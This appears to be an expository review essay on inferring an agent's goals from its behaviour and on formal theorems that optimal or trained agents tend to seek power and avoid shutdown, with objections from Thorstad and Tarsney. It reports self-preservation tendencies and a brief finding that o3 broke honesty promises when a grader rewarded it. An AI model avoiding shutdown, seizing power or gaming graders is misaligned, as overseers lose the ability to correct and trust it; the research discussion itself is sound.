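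By the stronger standard, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can safely be wrong only about the value of β. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0, and an agent takes them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the worst route is the most familiar. The observer will correctly identify the best route but rank the worst one second. This mistake causes harm only if the best route closes.

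An agent that usually makes the same mistake, such as the courier with the faulty map, can mislead an observer who uses either standard. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can also misread an agent that follows the closely related maximum causal entropy model. Suppose that turning left leads to a corridor worth 5.3, and turning right leads to a junction with two corridors worth 5 each. An agent that maximises causal entropy values having options, so it turns right about 60 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that turning right is better.

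### How small errors can become large ones

These standards don't distinguish a slightly wrong goal from a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced them with a distance between reward functions. The calculation first removes any differences that can't affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as an added constant, and then scales each reward function to the same size. If s(R) is the result, the distance is

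d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions have little to do with each other, which puts them about 0.7 apart. The distance has a practical meaning, because it limits how much someone could lose under the true reward by following the advice of the inferred one.

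Using this distance, Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for when assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to an error of at most ε in the inferred goal. The real agent must act exactly as a Boltzmann-rational agent would with some goal within ε of the real agent's goal. This is hard to check for a particular bias, so they also examine simpler kinds of error, with discouraging results.

A small error in the observed behaviour can lead an observer to infer the opposite preference. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 barely cares which door gets the parcel, so that the better turn is worth only 0.02 more. The courier then makes the better turn 50.5 per cent of the time. An observer who estimates 49.5 per cent would infer that the courier prefers the other turn, which is a distance of 1 from the truth. Skalse and Abate prove that such cases exist for every behavioural model in which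 a small change in reward causes only a small change in behaviour. Setting a minimum size for the rewards doesn't exclude these cases, because a reward function can contain large amounts that cancel out and don't affect any choice. An observer could exclude them by also assuming that the courier cares a lot about the choice.

A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause large errors. Suppose a courier with γ = 0.98 can stop at a depot that pays out 980 now and takes back 1,000 one step later. To this courier, the loan is worth

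980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0

so it makes no difference to what the courier does. Nor does the reverse deal, which costs 980 now and pays 1,000 a step later. But for someone with γ = 0.99, the loan is worth −10 and the reverse deal is worth +10. With larger sums, this difference outweighs everything else in the reward function, and a goal that includes the loan becomes almost the exact opposite of one that includes the reverse deal. The courier behaves in the same way for both goals, so an observer who assumes γ = 0.99 has to give the same answer for both. If the goals are a distance of 1 apart, that answer must be at least 0.5 from one of them. The same problem arises however close the two discount factors are, because the sums can always be larger.

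The observer must also know how the environment works. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent that tries to move right on a slippery grid is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one goal gives 3 points for going straight right and nothing for the diagonals, while another deducts 3 points for going straight right and gives 3 for each diagonal. Moves to the left score the same numbers with the signs reversed. Each attempt to move right is worth 1 point on average under either goal, so the agent acts the same way under both. But if the observer thinks the grid isn't slippery, the goals look like opposites, because one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left.

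These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's 2022 finding that Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds of error only when the observer needs only the best policies, because two goals can share their best policies while ranking the rest very differently. A wrong β is still harmless by the new measure. However, in 2022 they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, and in 2024 they proved that it might not.

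However, these are worst-case results. One bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail the test, even if the goals are as unlikely as ones that involve enormous loans from depots. If the observer knows that the courier is paid for delivering to one of two doors and loses a little with every step, the nearer door is the better destination whether γ is 0.98 or 0.99. Restricting the possible goals can therefore remove the problem, as long as the true goal is still among them. For people, the assumed discount factor may not be even approximately right. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, that is, steeply over the near future and less steeply later, which no single γ can describe.

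### Biases that reveal a goal

Chan and colleagues looked at typical cases instead of the worst ones. They simulated eight biases by changing one part of Bellman's equation at a time. An optimistic agent, for example, plans as if good outcomes were more likely than they are:

P′(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) exp(ω × value of reaching s′)

When ω is 0, the agent sees the true probabilities. As ω grows, the agent becomes more certain that things will go well. The researchers placed the agents in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each reward function was after up to 30 steps.

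When the observer knew the bias and its strength, seven of the eight biases could reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. The comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made the inference harder, so the result doesn't mean that biases usually help.

A bias is informative when it makes an agent's behaviour depend more on its goal. In one grid, a small reward was nearby and a larger one was further away, past a hole. An optimal agent always took the detour to the larger reward, so its behaviour didn't show whether the small one was worth anything. An agent that looked only five steps ahead went to the small reward if it was worth something, and to the larger one if it wasn't.

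The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward. Those that planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if their reward gave enough weight to speed. The observer at first gave each reward function a probability of 0.25. It typically still gave the true one 0.25 after watching a driver that planned seven steps ahead, but 0.50 after watching one that planned three steps ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

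An observer who wrongly assumes that a biased agent is Boltzmann-rational can infer its goal less accurately than one who ignores its behaviour. Suppose a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because it can't see a large one. The observer assumes the agent knows about both, and so concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much to the agent as the large one.

A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one test, the agent had a low discount factor, while the observer assumed it looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. This was the wrong kind of short-sightedness, but the observer still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

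This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, but the observer's task was easier. The observer had a short list of possible rewards that always included the true one and left out rewards with enormous loans that cancel out. The researchers also gave each agent a single bias, whereas people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. For the same reason, an observer who models a real person's biases can test how well the model predicts what the person does, but cannot directly check whether the inferred goal is what the person wants.

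## What each assumption allows us to predict in new situations

An observer with the wrong idea of an agent's goal may not find out until the agent's surroundings change. Suppose a courier is heading for the red door, which is on the left, but the observer thinks the goal is the left-hand door. Every prediction will be right until someone repaints the doors. Knowing the goal would solve this problem, but Bellot and colleagues show that this knowledge isn't enough to predict behaviour in a new environment, even if the agent is optimal.

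Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has complete records of what follows each decision in the training environment. They also assume that the agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, and that this model is exactly right about what each decision does in training. They call such an agent grounded. Even under these generous conditions, the agent's decisions in a new environment can be hard to predict, because several world models can match in the training environment and differ in the new one.

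### Two treatments and a second drug

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can identify. Blood pressure is at one of two levels, A or B:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
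| 1 | A | No | Yes |
| 2 | B | No | Yes |
| 3 | B | Yes | No |
| 4 | A | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | B | No | No |

In training, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose a hospital uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to A. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but the records don't show how the other three types respond to either treatment at level A.

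In one world model that fits the records, treatment 1 now works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In another, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. An AI with the first model would stay with treatment 1, and an AI with the second would switch to treatment 0, although both behaved identically in training.

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions as

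Δ(d over d∗) = E(Y | d) − E(Y | d∗)

Y is the agent's utility, which here is 1 for a healthy patient and 0 otherwise. Both averages are the agent's own estimates for the new environment. The observer can rule out decision d∗ if some other decision d has a gap above zero in every world model that fits the records. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

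There is no need to list the world models. If the change fixes a variable at the value z, and the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out d∗ exactly when

P(z and Y = 1 | d) > P(z and Y = 1 | d∗) + 1 − P(z | d∗)

The left side is the worst possible result of d, where the training cases that already had the value z and went well still go well, and all the others go badly. The right side is the best possible result of d∗, where all the others go well.

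For the medical AI, treatment 1's success rate after the change is between 0.4 and 1.0, and treatment 0's is between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1's rate minus treatment 0's could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the reverse difference could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Without any records, both would be −1.

This test is hard to pass unless the new situation was already common in training. If treatment 1 always worked at level A and treatment 0 never did, more than half the training patients would need to have been at level A. If treatment 0 instead worked half the time at that level, more than two-thirds would. The records must also include the outcomes of every decision, even those the agent considers inferior, so the agent must have experimented at some point.

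However, these are worst-case results. Some of the world models that fit the records are far-fetched, and an observer who gives them little weight can still make a reasonable forecast. To do so, the observer must assume something about which world models agents tend to learn, and that assumption doesn't follow from optimality.

### Imperfect agents and unknown changes

Suppose the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be off by up to 0.1 in the probability of any event. The smallest possible gaps then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues found the two new figures by sampling possible beliefs at random, so the true minimums may be slightly lower.

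The AI may also fail to choose the better treatment when the difference is small. Bellot and colleagues allow for this with a margin λ. The observer can then rule out d∗ only if, in every world model that fits,

Δ(d over d∗) > λ

Suppose 90 per cent of the training patients had level A, and that treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. After the change, treatment 1 works for at least 90 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 for at most 45 + 10 = 55 per cent. The gap is at least 0.35, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 if the margin λ is 0.1 but not if it is 0.4. The margin is a kind of competence assumption, but it is stricter than a limit on average loss because it applies to this particular decision.

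The AI might also have learned a slightly different goal. Suppose it has its own measure of health, and at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's. In the original example, the observer can then guarantee only that the gaps are no lower than −0.64 and −0.82. If the two measures might be unrelated, both lower bounds return to −1.

The observer can predict even less if the AI learns that something affecting blood pressure has changed, but not what. The smallest possible gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the records contain, so the observer can't rule anything out, even for a grounded agent that maximises utility perfectly. If the AI instead learns that 90 per cent of its new, older patients have level A, compared with 40 per cent in training, the guaranteed minimum gap rises only to −0.55 in favour of treatment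 1 and stays at −1 in favour of treatment 0.

The observer can make better predictions by watching the agent in several environments, or by learning which hidden factors could influence both blood pressure and health. Richens and colleagues' method of recovering a world model from an agent's choices would also help, but only for environments where the agent is competent.

An observer can't infer some of the agent's beliefs, however much of its behaviour they see. Suppose a treatment works for 80 per cent of one group of patients. The AI might believe that if those same patients had belonged to another group, it would have worked for any share of them, from none to all. Bellot and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, when fairness depends on what would have happened to the same people in another group.

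### Why optimal agents tend to keep their options open

In Bellot and colleagues' examples, the observer usually knows the agent's goal. Other researchers have tried to predict what agents will do when the goal is unknown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

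Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for optimal agents. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

V∗(s) is the best expected return from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there. Subtracting R(s) from V∗(s) leaves only future reward, which the factor in front converts to an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Then a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, while a state from which it can choose either of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

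The main theorems compare two actions, and they rest on four assumptions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The rewards depend on states.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The options that one action leaves open include a copy of those that the other leaves open, once we relabel some states.

Under these conditions, the action that leaves more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if we rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, the action with more options is strictly better for at least as many of these rearrangements as the other action is.

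*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example based on Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in only two of the six possible orders, so going right is optimal in the other four.

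An agent that maximises its long-run average reward heads for the best place to spend the rest of its time. If it can choose between shutdown and nine other places to stay, all with different rewards, shutdown is best in one out of ten ways of rearranging those rewards among the options. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies will tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

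An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only one in three randomly drawn reward functions.

Limited ability can even reverse which choice gives an agent more power. Turner and colleagues describe two rooms with an enormous number of possible actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. The right room leads to three final states, but for two of them, only one action works. An optimal agent has more power in the right room. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find both final states in the left room and only one in the right, so it has more power in the left room.

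### Agents that choose less well

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and assumed only that the agent's way of choosing is retargetable. A way of choosing is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever a goal makes death more likely than survival, rearranging the values that the goal assigns to outcomes can make survival more likely. If each goal that makes death more likely has n such rearrangements, and no two of these goals share any, then at least n times as many rearrangements make survival more likely as make death more likely.

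In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because we can swap death's value with the cherry's or the apple's. The table shows how several ways of choosing behave across the six orders:

| How Pac-Man chooses | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
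| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All except the last are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the outcomes available after surviving include n copies of those available after dying. An agent that always picks the worst outcome therefore tends to survive, as an optimal agent does, because more outcomes are available after surviving than after dying.

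Unlike optimality, competence is not enough to predict that Pac-Man will usually stay alive. Suppose his outcome may be worth up to 5 less than the best one. He could go to the ghost whenever death is worth 5 or 10, and otherwise choose the better fruit. He would never fall more than 5 short of the best outcome, but he would die in four of the six orders. The agent in the table that accepts anything worth at least 3 dies less often only because it chooses at random among acceptable outcomes.

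When the outcomes' values are well spread out, a tight loss bound can restore the prediction that the agent avoids shutdown. Suppose 1,000 outcomes, including shutdown, are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. An agent that always comes within 100 of the best can accept shutdown only if it is worth at least 900, which happens in 10.1 per cent of the rearrangements of values among outcomes. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in at least 89.9 per cent of rearrangements, compared with 99.9 per cent for an optimal agent. If many outcomes are worth nearly the same, we can predict much less from the bound.

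A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends Turner and colleagues' work to policies within ε of optimal. It concerns which action gives such agents more power. The Pac-Man example shows that this is a different question from which action they will take.

Retargetability also requires some ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards can't make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to collect items throughout the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, predictions based on retargetability become more reliable as agents improve, though they don't require agents to be optimal.

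The prediction also depends on what the agent's goals are about. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless he climbs down a ladder. If his goals concern only the first move, a different move is best under four-fifths of their rearrangements, and he dies. But if they concern where he ends up, climbing down is best under most rearrangements. The theorems therefore need a restriction on goals, for much the same reason that Shah's recipe for making any behaviour optimal does.

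### Agents that learn their goals in training

The goals that training produces aren't a random sample of every possible rearrangement. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that are compatible with training, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour was compatible both with wanting the coin and with wanting to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

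Krakovna and Kramar imagine that a trained agent arrives in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume the following:

- The agent has learned a goal, which works like a reward function, and acts optimally for it.
- Every goal compatible with training is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future.
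- It can't get back to any state that it visited in training.

They then prove that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, where n is the number of states the agent can reach and revisit often enough that the visits, after discounting, are worth more than a single visit. With nine such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least 90 per cent of the goals.

The proof swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of these n states. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be higher than the reward for any of these states, since the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. After the swap, carrying on is better, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. The swap doesn't affect how the agent would have behaved in training, where it never met either state.

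A more patient agent has a larger n. With γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

The prediction depends heavily on two of the assumptions. One is that rewards are never negative. If they could be, shutdown might be attractive as a way to end the costs, as for a courier who loses 1 with every step and has no parcels left. The other, that all compatible goals are equally likely, is harder to justify. It implies that training teaches the agent nothing about situations it hasn't met, but training is usually meant to teach something that carries over. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold.

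### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the fears that motivate them. He distinguishes between something being useful for an agent's goals and the agent actually pursuing that thing. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

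Under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, so gaining power need not mean disempowering humans. Those goals may include helping people or saving whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds some tendency for agents to preserve options but argues that disempowering humans could remove options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The objection therefore counts mainly against using the theorems as a complete argument, not against the more modest prediction about shutdown.

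Another of Thorstad's objections does threaten that prediction. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are three other places to stay, shutdown is the best of the four in 25 per cent of rearrangements. If Dreamland has 30 states, one of them is the best of the 33 in 91 per cent of rearrangements. The theorems would then imply that most agents choose Dreamland.

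If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. If it is wrong, the agent presumably cares little about which sheep it counts, so the number of states was never a good guide to what agents choose. Debreu's objection to Luce's rule raises the same problem, since listing nearly identical routes separately changes the rule's prediction. A defender of the theorems could group similar states, as Bobu and colleagues did with similar paths. But the observer would then need to know which differences matter to the agent. That is part of the agent's goal, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary to know.

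Thorstad also questions whether the rearrangements are relevant to real agents. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A rearrangement that swaps these values exists, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most rearrangements give a crime the highest value, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to be a criminal.

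This seems right, and Turner and colleagues anticipated part of it. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others. But they add that it may be hard to find rearrangements that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar come closer to an answer by excluding goals that conflict with training, but they still count the remaining goals equally. A convincing reply would need evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

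Thorstad offers some evidence of this kind. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem with the plan, but an answer to a question is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has a task to finish. For example, the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested often broke a promise of honesty when the grader supposedly rewarded breaking it. That is very far from trying to disempower anyone, so it doesn't refute Thorstad.

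In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, defending part of the idea in a more general setting. The agent can face any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and it maximises expected utility over the final outcomes. Its goal is random, with no outcome more likely than another to have a given value. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals in this setting, but that this may not help much with prediction. Without information about the agent's goals, an observer often can't tell which option gives it more power. For example, one option might bring money and another influential friends, and which is more useful depends on what the agent wants to do.

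The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option would let the agent bring about any outcome it likes, no other option can be better, whatever the agent's utility function. This holds for every goal, not just most, so neither Dreamland nor doubts about rearrangements affect it. But this reasoning requires the agent to care only about final outcomes. If it also cares how it gained its power, as Thorstad does about money, an outcome reached honestly differs from one reached by force, and seizing control can't produce the honest one. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts the common argument that sufficiently optimised agents must do so.

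### How much each prediction requires

These results suggest matching the assumption to the prediction:

| Prediction | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| Which of two nearly equal actions the agent takes | Optimality, the goal and the agent's world model |
| That the agent avoids an action much worse than another | Competence at this decision, the goal, and enough knowledge of the world model to be sure of the gap |
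| That an agent with an unknown goal avoids shutdown | Choices that respond to the values of outcomes, the ability to reach other outcomes, and evidence about which goals are likely |
| Which of two goals the agent follows once they conflict | Knowledge of its training or internals, or a test that separates the goals |

The difference between the first two rows matters when predicting which way a courier with a map will turn. If the red door is 3 steps away going left and 4 going right, only an observer who assumes optimality can be confident that the courier will turn left. If it is 3 steps away going left and 20 going right, the observer only needs to assume that the courier won't waste more than 10 steps on any delivery. This weaker assumption can also hold if the courier is tired or has a slightly inaccurate map.

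Assuming more skill doesn't help with the last row. Two optimal CoinRun agents, one whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level, behave identically as long as the coin is at the end. Two competent agents with those goals can also behave identically. But someone who knows that the coin was always at the end during training can infer that the agent may have learned either goal, and can move the coin to test which.
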